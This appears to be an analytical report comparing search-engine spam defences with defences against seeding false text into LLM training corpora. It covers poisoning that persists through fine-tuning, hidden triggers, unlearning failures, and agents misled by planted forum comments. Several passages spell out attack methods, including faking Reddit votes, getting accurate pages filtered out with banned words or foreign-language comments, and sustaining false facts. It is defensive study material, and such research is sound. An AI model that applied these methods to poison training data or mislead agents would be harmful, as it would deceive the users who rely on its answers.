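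The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) described Google's practice differently, arguing in its proposed findings that Gemini's pre-training data included questions and answers prepared from user data. Search Engine Roundtable's *Deposition* reports testimony by Phiroze Parakh, a Google engineering director, that search data helped to pre-train the model behind AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's results. These accounts may be compatible with the court's finding, because AI Overviews runs on a version of Gemini that the search team trains further. The court accepted that Google used search data for that further training, but said the government had never explained what kind or how much.

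Using clicks to choose pages is more relevant to corpus seeding than training on a log of clicks. Google trains Gemini on its own web collection, the Google Common Corpus, drawn from pages Googlebot has visited. According to the Department of Justice, the collection keeps search signals attached to the pages. The department also cited an internal document saying that Google had approved using such signals in pre-training to "upweight good authoritative pages and downweight the spammy, untrustable ones".

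Approval does not prove that Google went ahead, and it is unclear from the quoted passage which signals were meant. If page quality was one of them, clicks would probably have only a small, indirect effect, because Google calculates most of that score from the page itself. The trial record does not establish how much the spam score depends on user behaviour. Still, if Google weights its training pages this way, it has a defence that developers who use Common Crawl cannot easily copy.

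Click data has a more certain role when Gemini searches for information. Google finds pages for Gemini's answers with a fast version of its search system based on RankEmbed, which was trained partly on click logs. A planted page that Gemini was trained on may therefore not appear when Gemini searches for the same subject. A developer could compare Gemini's answers with and without search and investigate where they disagree.

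Chatbot logs are another possible source. A user who corrects a chatbot gives its developer evidence that an answer was wrong. But if the answer came from training rather than a live search, the developer would still have to work out which pages in the training corpus led the model to give it.

### Reddit votes

Developers without a search engine have used other evidence that people find a page interesting. OpenAI built WebText, the corpus behind its 2019 model GPT-2, from about 8 million documents linked in Reddit posts with a score (roughly upvotes minus downvotes) of at least three. The research group EleutherAI used the same threshold for OpenWebText2, a larger public version of WebText.

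A vote is some evidence that a person found a link worthwhile, and it comes from outside the page. But people also vote for jokes, outrage and headlines they haven't clicked on. A Reddit post starts with one point from its author, so a spammer with two spare accounts could easily get any page past WebText's three-point threshold. When OpenAI collected WebText, hardly anyone had a reason to do this to influence a training corpus, but anyone trying to plant text in one today would.

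A higher threshold would be harder to fake, but it would leave even fewer pages. WebText's 8 million documents are less than 0.1% of the 9.7 billion left in the *Olmo 3* pool after deduplication. For GPT-3, OpenAI instead included WebText among the good examples for its quality classifier, much as *DataComp-LM* later used top-rated Reddit answers.

This step gives up the main advantage of votes. The classifier has learned what upvoted text looks like, but nobody has voted on the new pages it scores. An attacker no longer needs fake accounts and can instead imitate the style of upvoted text.

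### Popularity lists and empty audiences

Another option is a list of popular sites. Google publishes broad popularity bands for millions of sites based on visits by Chrome users, which gives developers a rough public substitute for one of Google's private signals. Tranco, a list made for researchers, averages several rankings over a month to reduce the effect of brief bursts of fake traffic. Its creators reported in 2019 that a single web request could be enough to put a site among the top million on Alexa, then the best-known list.

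Popularity lists rank whole sites, so they don't help detect a planted comment on a popular newspaper's page. They would also favour anyone who rents space on a well-known site or breaks into one. A developer who kept only listed sites would lose most small ones, including many that are the only source on their subject.

Comparing a site's audience with its output may be more useful. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 across 150 domains, most of which had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month. That is an average of 2,000 new articles per domain each month, or at least two for every visitor. A commercial publisher could hardly survive on so little traffic, so whoever pays for the articles must have a reason other than profit.

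This comparison resembles Nagel's rule for Common Crawl, which flags obscure domains with huge numbers of subdomains. The comparison could catch a large operation even if every article were well written. But court records, patent collections and scientific databases also have many pages and few readers, so a developer would have to review the flagged sites rather than drop them automatically.

Publishers can evade a check on site traffic by buying automated visits, which cost little if the developer relies on outside estimates of traffic, or by spreading their pages over many domains. A site with 50 articles and ten visitors a month looks like any of thousands of personal blogs, and 20 such sites could hold 1,000 planted pages. Traffic estimates for sites that small are also unreliable.

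### A spam filter that worked without clicks

The best evidence that spam can be filtered from a crawl without click data comes from *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets* (Cormack, Smucker and Clarke, 2010). The study used ClueWeb09, a research crawl of about a billion pages from early 2009. Research teams had used its 504 million English pages in TREC, an annual contest for search systems, and had done badly. Cormack and colleagues sampled top-ten results from one of their own systems and judged 81 percent to be spam.

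Their filter is extremely simple. It breaks the first 35,000 bytes of a page into overlapping sequences of four bytes, so "spammy" gives "spam", "pamm" and "ammy". Each sequence has a weight, learned from examples, which is positive if it is more typical of spam. The filter adds up the weights of the sequences present on the page:

score = Σ w(s) ≈ log [P(spam) / P(not spam)]

It ignores links and does not count how often a sequence occurs. An ordinary desktop computer scored the whole English collection in about 48 hours.

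The team trained three versions of the filter on different examples and averaged their scores. The table's last column gives the chance that a filter scores a random spam page higher than a random good one, measured on search results that another member of the team judged separately.

| Training examples | New human labelling | Spam ranked above good page |
|---|---|---|
| 8,241 pages from British sites that earlier researchers had labelled | None | 94% |
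| Top results for 1,000 popular queries, all assumed to be spam, and 10,000 pages from a web directory, all assumed to be good | None | 88% |
| 756 search results from ClueWeb09 | 2 hours 20 minutes | 92% |
| All three filters combined | – | 95% |

Across the 37 TREC entries that used the full English collection, an average of 25 percent of the top ten results were relevant. Using the combined filter to remove the spammiest 70 percent of the collection raised that average to 42 percent. The figure rose for every entry but one, which consisted entirely of Wikipedia pages. One of the team's own entries went from last place, at 8 percent, to 44 percent, better than any unfiltered entry.

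The team chose the 70 percent cut-off after seeing these results, which may make the filter look slightly better than it is. But they also tested a gentler method that moved suspected spam down the list instead of deleting it. They chose its settings using 49 of the 50 TREC queries, tested them on the remaining one, and repeated this for every query. The share of relevant results in the top 30 still rose from 26 to 39 percent.

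So a filter that used no click data removed a lot of spam from a fixed crawl, which is close to what a training corpus developer has to do. One of its three versions used a little information about searchers, taken from lists of popular queries that search engines and shopping sites had published. The team reasoned that spammers would have stuffed their pages with those words. But the version trained on British sites used no query data and identified spam better.

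Using popular queries to find spam would be less useful against corpus seeding. The method works because search spammers target the queries that many people make, so results for "britney spears", the most popular query on the list, were full of spam. Someone who wants a model to repeat a false name for a bridge's designer has no reason to include popular search terms.

### A test for a corpus

Cormack and colleagues could measure success because TREC supplied queries and people to judge the results. They deliberately defined spam broadly, as any page unlikely to be relevant to a query that might retrieve it, so they didn't have to guess at anyone's motives. They also saw no harm in a filter that happened to catch other kinds of low-quality pages. This approach is reasonable for search, but the false bridge article is relevant to a question about the bridge. A TREC judge could therefore have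 counted it as a good result, which would have raised the score of a filter that kept it.

The tests that developers use to judge a corpus don't detect seeding either. A test for seeding would need planted text that the developer can track. The developer could add false pages about obscure subjects to a copy of the raw crawl, along with the same number of accurate pages on the same subjects, run the pipeline, and count how many of each survive. Graf and colleagues did part of this when they compared pages containing planted comments with pages containing the original comments.

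A filter can remove a lot of planted text without reducing its influence if it also removes accurate pages. Suppose 450 false pages and 50 true ones discuss the bridge, and a filter removes 70 percent of both. That leaves 135 false pages and 15 true ones, so nine-tenths of the pages are still false. The filter helps only if it removes a larger share of the false pages than of the true ones. A hidden trigger has no accurate text to counter it, so the number of surviving pages matters more than their share.

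To complete the test, the developer would train one small model on the filtered corpus with the planted pages and another on the same corpus without them, then ask both who designed the bridge. The developer can't test every obscure fact, so it has to choose which ones to test. Query logs could help with that choice, though clicks would not. A company that runs a search engine or chatbot can see which obscure questions people ask, and could start with those that only a handful of pages in its corpus answer.

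## Demotion after the fact versus text already learned

An article that names the wrong engineer for a bridge is harder to deal with once a model has learned the error than when the article appears in search results. A search company can lower the article in its results and leave everything else as it was. Search companies have always let some spam through, and they can tolerate it in large part because they can repair their results quickly.

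### J.C. Penney in February 2011

For months, including the 2010 Christmas season, the American department store chain J.C. Penney ranked at or near the top of Google for searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". It ranked above Samsonite's own site for "Samsonite carry on luggage". David Segal traced the rankings to links from other sites in his New York Times article *The Dirty Little Secrets of Search* (2011). A search expert working with him found 2,015 pages with phrases such as "evening dresses" linked to Penney's site. Many had nothing to do with clothes, including one on a nuclear engineering site.

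| Date (2011) | What happened | Penney's average position for 59 searches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The links were still working | 1.3 |
| 8 February | A change to Google's algorithm had begun to take effect | 4 |
| 9 February | Google took manual action in the evening, and within two hours Penney fell from 1st to 71st for the Samsonite search | – |
| 10 February | The manual action had reached most of the searches | 52 |
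| 12 February | The New York Times published the story | – |
| May | Penney's rankings returned after about 90 days, according to Search Engine Land | – |

Penney denied knowing about the links and dismissed its search consultants. Google had caught Penney's site breaking its rules three times before, most recently in November 2010, yet still missed the scheme during the busiest shopping weeks of the year. Google's response in February could not restore the sales competitors had lost. But correcting the search results took only hours, and Google did not need to have any of the 2,015 pages taken down. It could also reverse the penalty later.

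The number of people a planted page misleads is roughly

people per day × (days until discovery + days until repair)

Suppose a false search result misleads 1,000 people a day. If the search company discovers it after 100 days and takes one day to fix it, 101,000 people are misled. If a model misleads people at the same rate and its developer also discovers the problem after 100 days, but then needs 200 days to replace the model, the total is 300,000. A search company can therefore concentrate on discovery, while a model developer also has to worry about how long the repair takes.

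### The live page and the archive

Planted text can sit in four places, and removing it from one does not remove it from the others.

| Place | Who can act | What they can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live page | The site's owner or moderators | Delete the text, so that later visitors and crawls don't get it | Copies from earlier crawls |
| Crawl archive | Common Crawl | Hide the address from its index and skip it in future | The stored copy |
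| Next corpus | Each model developer | Leave the page out | Models already trained, and other developers' corpora |
| Trained model | The model's developer | Retrain, correct or partly "unlearn" | Copies of the model that other people have downloaded |

Deleting a live page is easiest when the site's owner is a victim, as with a hacked newspaper. If the attacker owns the site, a developer can only complain to the hosting company.

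An investigation by Alex Reisner in The Atlantic found that articles remained in Common Crawl's archive after their publishers asked for their removal. Common Crawl responded in a statement on 4 November 2025, which PPC Land reported. It stores pages in WARC files and says it cannot edit them after publication without breaking their integrity. Its storage logs show no changes to content files since 2016. When Common Crawl accepts a removal request, it excludes the address from later crawls and makes it inaccessible through its public search tools. The stored copy may therefore still exist even if a search returns "no captures".

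The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023, but Reisner still found many of them in 2025. Common Crawl's lawyer told the Danish Rights Alliance in December 2024 that about half of its members' content was gone. That is hard to reconcile with files that nobody has changed since 2016. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, did not tell Reisner where such percentages came from.

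These were copyright disputes, but someone who reported a planted article would face the same obstacle. Even if Common Crawl rewrote its files, the text would survive in the more than 50 filtered datasets that developers have made from the archive, since people keep their own copies of those.

A permanent archive also helps defenders. If someone buys a lapsed domain and alters its pages, the older captures still hold the accurate text, and the capture dates show when the text changed.

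### Filtering old crawls again

A developer can leave a page out of the next corpus even if Common Crawl keeps it, and a new filter works on old crawls as well as new ones. *Olmo 3* applied filters from 2025 on a large scale to pages that Common Crawl had fetched as early as 2013. The TildeOpen developers excluded the Pravda network by name, although its pages were already in the archive.

So demotion does exist for training data, but it takes effect between training runs. In one respect it goes further than demotion in search, which could not undo the effect of Penney's earlier rankings on its competitors. Suppose a developer learns in 2026 that 450 false pages about the bridge all came from one owner's sites. One blocklist entry per domain removes those pages from every existing crawl, and a new model trained from scratch on the filtered data will have learned nothing from them.

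The developer first has to find the pages. If the model gives a false answer, the developer can start by searching the corpus for the wrong engineer's name and looking at where it occurs. With a hidden trigger, the developer has no known phrase to search for until someone discovers it by chance.

By the time it is discovered, the claim may also have spread beyond the blocked domains, partly because people have published answers from the model that learned it. Each developer filters separately, so a team that still trains on an old ready-made dataset such as C4 doesn't benefit from another developer's blocklist.

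### What survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning might remove planted behaviour without anyone having to find it. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models from scratch in five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web and other text. In the main tests, they poisoned 0.1 percent of the tokens, using one of four attacks on each model. They then fine-tuned the models, first on examples of helpful and safe answers and then on pairs of answers, to train them to favour the better answer in each pair.

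| What the planted text taught | Trigger phrase needed | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with gibberish | Yes | Persisted, with gibberish in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeat the text of the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Persisted, and in the larger models leaked more than a hand-written attack on a clean model |
| Obey harmful requests | Yes | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |
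| Prefer one product, or state a false fact | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |

The third attack failed because the models had never learned it properly, not because safety training removed it. Even before safety training, they could not answer harmful requests coherently when the trigger was present, and often produced nonsense instead. Zhang and colleagues think a more capable model, or more poisoned text, might produce a different result.

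The team also tried the gibberish attack with less poisoned data, and it still persisted when only 0.001 percent of the tokens, or one million, were poisoned. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote as fluently as clean ones, so ordinary testing would not have exposed them.

The bias towards products and false facts is harder to interpret, because Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed most of a planted preference. The format of the text may explain some of the difference. Zhang's team wrote its poison as conversations between a user and an assistant, in the layouts of five existing chatbots. This is much closer to how people use the finished model than a comment under a news article is. The team also trained its models on only about 5 percent of the text in a full training run, and counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect. The experiment shows that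 fine-tuning can't be relied on to remove the effects of poisoning, but not how much of a planted belief would remain in a current commercial model.

Zhang and colleagues expect most filters to miss the false facts. They think a filter for improbable text might catch the gibberish, which was the only attack they showed working with very little poisoned data.

### Taking text out of a trained model

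The only certain way to remove a document's influence is to retrain the model without it. Restarting from a copy saved before the model saw any planted text usually saves little training, because developers shuffle their documents. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through a training run, the first will appear on average after 1/251 of the run, or about 0.4 percent, so the developer would have to repeat almost all of it.

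Researchers have therefore looked for shortcuts, known as machine unlearning. A simple version continues training with two opposing aims, which is to minimize

L(keep) − λ × L(forget)

L measures how badly the model predicts a set of texts. The formula rewards the model for predicting the texts worth keeping and for failing to predict the planted ones, and λ sets the balance between the two. If λ is too low, the model retains the planted text, and if it is too high, the model gets worse overall.

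*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2025) tested several practical unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. None reliably removed the effects of the poison, even with a generous computing budget. Unlearning can also hide knowledge instead of removing it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) found that fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps.

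*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), by Lee and colleagues, gives more reason for hope. Their method applies ordinary unlearning to a model, copies it, damages the copy's weights with random noise, and trains the copy to imitate the unlearned model's answers. Knowledge that the unlearned model only suppresses mostly doesn't pass to the copy. In their tests, this method was nearly as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 percent of the compute. So full retraining has alternatives, but the best-tested one still needs most of the compute. The experiments also removed whole areas of ability, which is a different task from removing one planted sentence or a trigger nobody has identified.

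Filtering before training looks much stronger. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. They used keywords to find suspicious documents and a classifier to judge them. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times better than safeguards added after training, with no loss of unrelated abilities. This is good evidence that keeping material out of training lasts better than correcting a model afterward. But the team knew which subject to remove and could accept losing harmless documents about it. Someone defending against corpus seeding doesn't know the subject in advance, and removing everything about the bridge would also remove its true name.

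A known false belief is the easiest to correct, because the developer can teach the right answer instead of erasing the wrong one. The developer could train the model on synthetic documents that correctly name the bridge's engineer, much as Slocum and colleagues used synthetic documents to teach false claims. Traces of the old answer might remain, but a user who asks about the bridge would usually get the right one.

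"Irreversible" is thus too strong for most of what seeding can do to a model. A developer can correct a false claim once someone reports it, and can keep the source out of the next model. The word fits better for a hidden trigger that nobody has found, which stays for as long as people use the model. It also fits models whose weights the developer has published, because the developer can issue a corrected version but cannot recall any copies people have downloaded.

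Developers could measure how well their repairs work by planting harmless triggers in large training runs, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. Because they would know each trigger, they could check after every later stage of training whether it still set off the planted behaviour.

### Spam rules for AI answers

The *Deep Ignorance* models could still use information missing from their training data when it appeared in their prompt. Likewise, a model trained on a clean corpus can repeat a false claim it finds on the web. But a retrieved claim stays outside the model, so search engines' methods for fighting spam apply again. Removing the page or demoting it in the results can keep the claim out of the next answer.

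Google's clarification of its spam rules on 15 May 2026 relies on demotion after the fact. PPC Land (2026) reported that the clarification added no new rules and applied all the existing ones to AI Overviews and to AI Mode, a more extensive form of AI search. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower in those features or disappear. The documentation also discusses "inauthentic mentions", such as forum posts that praise a product so that AI answers will pick up the praise, but Google says only that seeking them "isn't as helpful as it might seem".

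Google has often needed years to go from a rule to reliable detection. In 2025 it was still developing automatic detection for the site reputation rule it had announced the year before. It launched Penguin against link spam in 2012 but did not use SpamBrain, its current spam-fighting system, to detect such links until December 2022.

Mentions may be harder to police than links. In *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, Southern (2026) pointed to Cornell Tech research on how hard it is to stop manipulation at its source. In a Cornell Tech study, *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) examined AI agents that run many searches and write a report with citations. The searches vary, but on many subjects they keep returning the same few Reddit threads and other pages that anyone can add to. An attacker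 can therefore add to a thread that already ranks highly instead of having to get a new page to the top of the results.

The team tested three open-source agents on 176 questions. To avoid misleading real people, they altered the search results sent to the agents instead of changing web pages. In the snippet for one page, they added about 13 words recommending something that didn't exist. Depending on the agent, 22 to 37 percent of the reports then mentioned the made-up item. One report described Sol Azteca, a fictitious Austin restaurant, as "highly recommended". The rates for OpenAI's and Google's agents are unknown because the team could not run the attack on them without publishing false text.

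They then tried defences at three points:

- **Blocking sources:** Dropping eight sites with user-written content stopped the attack on those sites. It cut the pages one agent used per question from 12.5 to 10.2, and the quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.
- **Screening what the agent reads:** Software that looks for unnatural text did little better than chance, and it erred in the wrong direction. The planted sentences were more fluent than what people normally write on forums, so a filter for odd text would have thrown out the honest comments first.
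- **Checking the finished report:** A poisoned report was more like the clean report on the same question than two clean reports on related questions were like each other. One sentence had changed and everything else was normal.

The researchers conclude that blocking reduces quality too much. Their own scores hardly support that, although they argue that the scores don't capture the value of first-hand experience. They also tested blocking on only one agent. Google faces a similar choice when a Reddit thread contains 200 honest comments and one planted one, because lowering the thread in search results would hide all 201.

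Moderators can act more precisely by deleting individual comments. After an early version of the study appeared, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements said that people were already attacking the forum this way, and changed their practices. Once a moderator deletes such a comment and the search index updates, the comment stops affecting answers, but any copy that Common Crawl has already taken stays available for training.

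### Lists in which companies rank themselves first

The best test so far of whether search can correct AI answers involves a simple trick in which a software company publishes an article ranking the best products in its field and puts its own first. By May 2025, this was often enough to get AI Overviews to cite the company's claim to be the best.

Google seems to have acted first on ordinary rankings. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, Ray examined more than 40 sites whose search traffic began to fall around 20 January 2026. Many of them had hundreds of such lists. According to research collected in *Has Google demoted listicles?* (Indig, 2026), several software brands lost 29 to 49 percent of their search visibility within weeks. ChatGPT's citations of lists fell by 30 percent between December and January.

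Ray, a search consultant, then looked at how AI Overviews used the lists. She collected answers to 100 questions such as "best survey software" on three dates from April to June. The answers cited 323 lists in which the publisher promoted itself, but in 224 cases (69 percent) they did not recommend the publisher. They often recommended its competitors on the list instead. For project management software, Google cited lists by Wrike, Paymo, Celoxis and Kanbanchi but recommended Asana, Monday, ClickUp and Notion.

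Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that by October the figure was 83 percent and AI Overviews had cut its citations of such lists by 38 percent. Ray has a commercial interest, since she advises companies that Google has demoted. Her first study also has no figures from before Google's supposed change, and an obscure company might not have been recommended anyway. The rise from 69 to 83 percent is better evidence that something changed, though only Google knows whether the change was a spam measure.

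Other figures suggest that the trick still works a little. In September, Rijo (2026) reported in *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds* that AI answers mentioned a company 39 percent of the time when they cited its own list, against 19 percent otherwise. Recommendations rose much less. Well-known companies may get more citations and mentions anyway, so the lists may not have caused the whole difference.

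The lists still appeared on 55.1 percent of the first pages of results that Indig studied, according to Rijo (2026) in *Vendor listicles gain 38% median traffic since Google's January demotion*. The traffic gain in the title doesn't necessarily contradict Ray, who studied sites that published the lists in bulk. Google may have demoted those sites without demoting a typical single list.

Changes to retrieval can also hurt sites that have done nothing wrong. *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026) reported in November that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers had fallen by up to 90 percent while their Google rankings held steady. If the drop was a mistake, OpenAI can reverse it as quickly as Google restored Penney's rankings.

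These demotions don't affect the training crawl. A list that Google no longer trusts for its answers is still on its publisher's website, where CCBot can fetch it, and neither Google nor OpenAI publishes which sites it has demoted. A developer who builds a corpus from Common Crawl would have to find the same lists independently, but could do so with a simple rule, since the publisher's name is both in the web address and at the top of the list.

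## Negative SEO and the choice to ignore rather than penalize

J.C. Penney lost its rankings because of links on other people's websites, and the company denied knowing about them. If Google punishes a site for such links, a competitor could buy them to harm the site. This would be a form of negative SEO, which means creating spam signals around a rival's site so that a search engine punishes it. According to *Extending the BEND Framework to Webgraphs* (2025), a common method is to pay a third party for links to the rival from disreputable sites.

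### The case for ignoring bad links

A search company that finds suspicious links to a site can devalue them, which means ignoring them, or it can penalize the site, which means lowering its rank. The argument for devaluing is short:

1. Outsiders can create some of the signals about a site, such as links to it.
2. If the search company lowers a site because of such a signal, outsiders can lower the site.
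3. If the company ignores the signal, they can't.

The drawback of ignoring spam links is that a spammer whose links fail loses only the effort of placing them. Suppose 1,000 links cost $100 and Google recognizes them as spam 80 percent of the time. If Google misses them, the site they point to earns an extra $1,000. If Google catches them and penalizes the site, the site loses $2,000 and its closest rival gains $500.

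| Who buys the links | Average result if Google ignores bad links | Average result if Google penalizes the site |
|---|---|---|
| The site's owner | 0.2 × $1,000 − $100 = $100 gain | 0.2 × $1,000 − 0.8 × $2,000 − $100 = $1,500 loss |
| The rival | $100 loss | 0.8 × $500 − $100 = $300 gain |

With these figures, spam is worth trying if Google ignores bad links, but penalizing them makes it worthwhile to sabotage a competitor. Google could avoid the choice if it knew who had bought the links, but it can rarely be sure.

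### Penguin and the disavow tool

Google used to tell site owners in its help pages that there was "almost nothing a competitor can do" to harm their ranking. By mid-March 2012, it promised only that it "works hard to prevent" such harm (Schwartz, 2012, *Google’s New Stance On Negative SEO*). The Penguin update launched in April, so the new wording wasn't a response to complaints about it.

Google had typically ignored bad links, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Launches Disavow Links Tool*, but during 2012 it began to count some of them against the site they pointed to. Site owners worried about sabotage, and some people started charging to remove links.

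On 16 October 2012, Google released a tool for disavowing links, described in *A new tool to disavow links* (2012). A site owner uploads a text file listing the pages or domains whose links Google should ignore. Google said it would usually follow the list, though this could take weeks. The tool was mainly for owners Google had already warned about unnatural links, and Google told them to try to get the links removed first.

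Some site owners voiced their worries in comments under the announcement. One wrote that somebody had pointed 1,000 spam links at a site he managed, and that Penguin had then cut its daily visitors from 80,000 to 40,000. Nobody appears to have verified his account. Another commenter feared that spammers would take the tool as permission to build bad links, since they could disavow them later.

Search Engine Land asked Matt Cutts, the head of Google's web spam team, why Google didn't simply discount bad links. He talked instead about how Google's disavow tool let site owners start afresh. A victim could use the tool to have hostile links ignored, but first had to notice the attack and list the links.

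Recovery could also be slow, because Google updated the list of sites affected by Penguin only occasionally. It updated the list in October 2014 and not again until September 2016, so an owner who cleaned up a site in early 2015 could have waited more than a year and a half for the list to reflect the change.

The September 2016 version of Penguin ran continuously. Gary Illyes of Google wrote in *Penguin is now part of our core algorithm* (2016) that changes would usually take effect soon after Google revisited a page. Penguin also "devalues spam" now instead of lowering the whole site's ranking. A site could still drop if its ranking had depended on the discounted links, but it would not receive an extra penalty.

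Some people in the industry expected this to encourage spam. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Not Concerned With Negative SEO With New Penguin 4.0* (2016) relayed a warning that faster updates would let spammers test their methods faster.

### How well attested the attacks were

Three public tests from 2012 gave mixed results:

- **TastyPlacement:** This marketing firm attacked a site of its own. According to DataReign's *Malicious Linking Can Drop a Competitor's Rankings*, it used 56,000 junk links on a site it had not promoted for a year. Michael David (2012), in *Infographic: Testing Negative SEO*, reported that the site had dropped to the fourth page of results for "pool cleaning houston".
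- **Dan Thies:** People who said they were attacking this search marketer's site published its rankings, which WordStream's *Online Marketing Blog Roundup* (2012) reproduced. In a month it went from 11th to outside the top 1,000 for "seo" and from 3rd to 34th for "seo book". But the attackers also found about 5,000 links that somebody else had built.
- **SEOmoz:** The head of this SEO company invited people to attack its site. Google sent the company a warning about unnatural links, but its rankings did not seem to suffer, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Did Negative SEO Beat SEOmoz?* (2012).

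TastyPlacement's test is the cleanest, but it covered one weak site, and Google updated Penguin in late May, around the time of the test. The Thies rankings showing a drop appeared four days before Penguin launched, so if hostile links caused the drop, some other part of Google's system was already penalizing sites for them.

Google has much better data on whether negative SEO works, though it also has an interest in the answer. Illyes later recalled that, around the time of Penguin's release, he asked for examples of negative SEO. He received hundreds and thought only one might be genuine, as Search Engine Journal reported in *Google Gives Exact Reason Why Negative SEO Doesn’t Work*. He made one such request in October 2016, just after Penguin stopped demoting sites. If he was recalling that request, his sample may be weak evidence about the years when Penguin still demoted them.

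Successful attacks were therefore probably possible for a time but rare. Even so, a threat can work if the victim believes it. By 2014 some SEO consultants were threatening their own clients with negative SEO, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *SEOs: Negative SEO On Google Much Easier Now* (2014).

### Where Google still penalizes

In 2021, Google's search advocate John Mueller said that Google ignores most bad links, but that its systems may lose trust in a whole site if they find a very strong pattern they can't isolate (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Said The Penguin Algorithm May Not Just Ignore Links*, 2021). In principle, a large enough attack could create such a pattern. But when someone asked in 2024 about sabotage through "toxic" links, Illyes said he would ignore them, according to Google's (2024) transcript.

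Human reviewers can still penalize a site for buying links. Google's *Manual actions report* warns that reviewers may rank some or all of the site's pages lower or remove them from search results. Google's *Unnatural links to your site*, an undated help page, describes a milder action for links that may be outside the owner's control, in which Google discounts the links but takes no action against the site's overall ranking. The disavow tool still exists, but Google's *Disavow links to your site* recommends it only for owners with many bad links that have led to a manual action or probably will.

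Penalties make more sense when a site's owner controls the signal. Illyes told Search Engine Land that Panda, unlike Penguin, still demotes sites. Panda's demotions depend on a site's own content, which a rival usually can't change. When visitors add spam to an otherwise good site, Google's reviewers generally act only against the pages that contain it. But they may act against an entire free hosting service if a large share of its pages are spam.

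### Signals a stranger can set in a training crawl

Model developers face the same choice whenever a filter responds to something the page's author didn't write. Someone could use such a filter to keep an accurate page out of training data. There seem to be no documented cases, but the motive is easy to see.

Suppose again that five pages in a corpus name the bridge's real engineer, so an attacker has to publish about 820 false pages to make up nine-tenths of the text on the question. If the attacker gets four of the accurate pages filtered out, about 164 false pages are enough.

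| What a stranger can do | Step that responds | Possible harm to an innocent page |
|---|---|---|
| Post comments in another language or full of repetition | Language, repetition and quality filters | The whole page falls below a threshold |
| Post a banned word | Word list | The whole page disappears |
| Copy the page to another site | Deduplication | The copy survives instead of the original |
| Link to the page from spam sites | Link-based filters, where developers use them | The page looks like part of a link scheme |
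| Put the site's advertising ID on spam sites | Checks for common ownership | The site looks like one of the spammer's |

A banned-word filter is the easiest kind for an attacker to exploit. C4 drops any page containing a word from a list of obscenities that was originally used to clean up a search engine's suggested queries. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* shows that this rule reduced C4 from 395 million pages to 365 million. An attacker could get an entire article removed by posting one comment that contains a listed word, provided text extraction kept the comment.

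The rule removed many innocent pages even when no one was attacking it. In a sample of 100,000 excluded pages, only 31 percent fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The rule also removed 42 percent of the pages that a classifier identified as African American English, compared with 6.2 percent of those it identified as white-aligned English. The study recommends against filtering with such lists.

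More recent filters screen for dangerous subjects. *Deep Ignorance* notes that by August 2025, several leading developers had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from training data. If such a filter judged whole pages, a stranger could try to trigger it by pasting a passage about biological weapons under the bridge article.

Copying a page can erase it from the corpus if the pipeline removes exact copies before it applies its blocklist, as *CuraWeb* does. Suppose an attacker copies the accurate bridge page to a blocked spam domain. If deduplication happens to keep the spam domain's copy, the blocklist then deletes it and the corpus has no copy left. Running the blocklist first, as *Olmo 3* does, removes the spam copy and leaves the original.

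Hostile links are less of a threat, because most text pipelines ignore links. They can't lower a site's harmonic centrality either, since an extra link can only shorten the routes to it. But some link measures are vulnerable. *Extending the BEND Framework to Webgraphs* scores the weakness of a site's links roughly as

1 − (average rating of the linking sites, out of 100)/100

A site with 100 links from sites rated 60 scores 0.40. If a stranger adds 900 links from sites rated 1, the average rating falls to 6.9 and the score rises to 0.93. If a developer dropped sites with high scores, anyone could get a competitor's site dropped by adding enough links to it from low-rated sites.

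Spammers can also fake evidence of common ownership. He and Govindan linked 18 content farm sites through their shared advertising account, but a site's advertising ID is often visible in its HTML. A spammer could copy a rival's ID onto 20 spam sites, so a developer should look for evidence that is harder to copy before blocking a group of sites.

### Twelve comments under a good article

Suppose a local history society has a website of 80 good pages, including an accurate 600-word article in English about the bridge. An attacker posts comments in another language under the article. The pipeline keeps a page only if a classifier gives it a probability above 65 percent of being in English, the threshold in the *Olmo 3* filters that Graf and colleagues tested.

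A simple fastText classifier would convert the average evidence from the page's words, x, into a probability:

P(English) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

If the article's words average +4, the article alone has a 98 percent probability of being English. If the comments' words average −4 and there are m of them, the page as a whole scores

x = (600 × 4 − m × 4)/(600 + m)

Graf and colleagues' planted comments averaged 37.5 words. Eleven comments of that length lower the probability to 68 percent, and the page still passes. A twelfth lowers it to 64 percent, and the page fails. A real language detector compares many languages and uses parts of words, so the exact number would differ, but it would still be easier to get a short article filtered out than a long one.

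| Developer's response | Good pages lost | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the domain | 80 | The attacker removes the society's whole site |
| Drop the page | 1 | The attacker removes the accurate article |
| Cut out the comments before scoring | 0 | Honest comments disappear too |

Graf and colleagues' planted comments did not have this effect, but the team wrote them to survive filtering, whereas this attacker wants the page to be filtered out.

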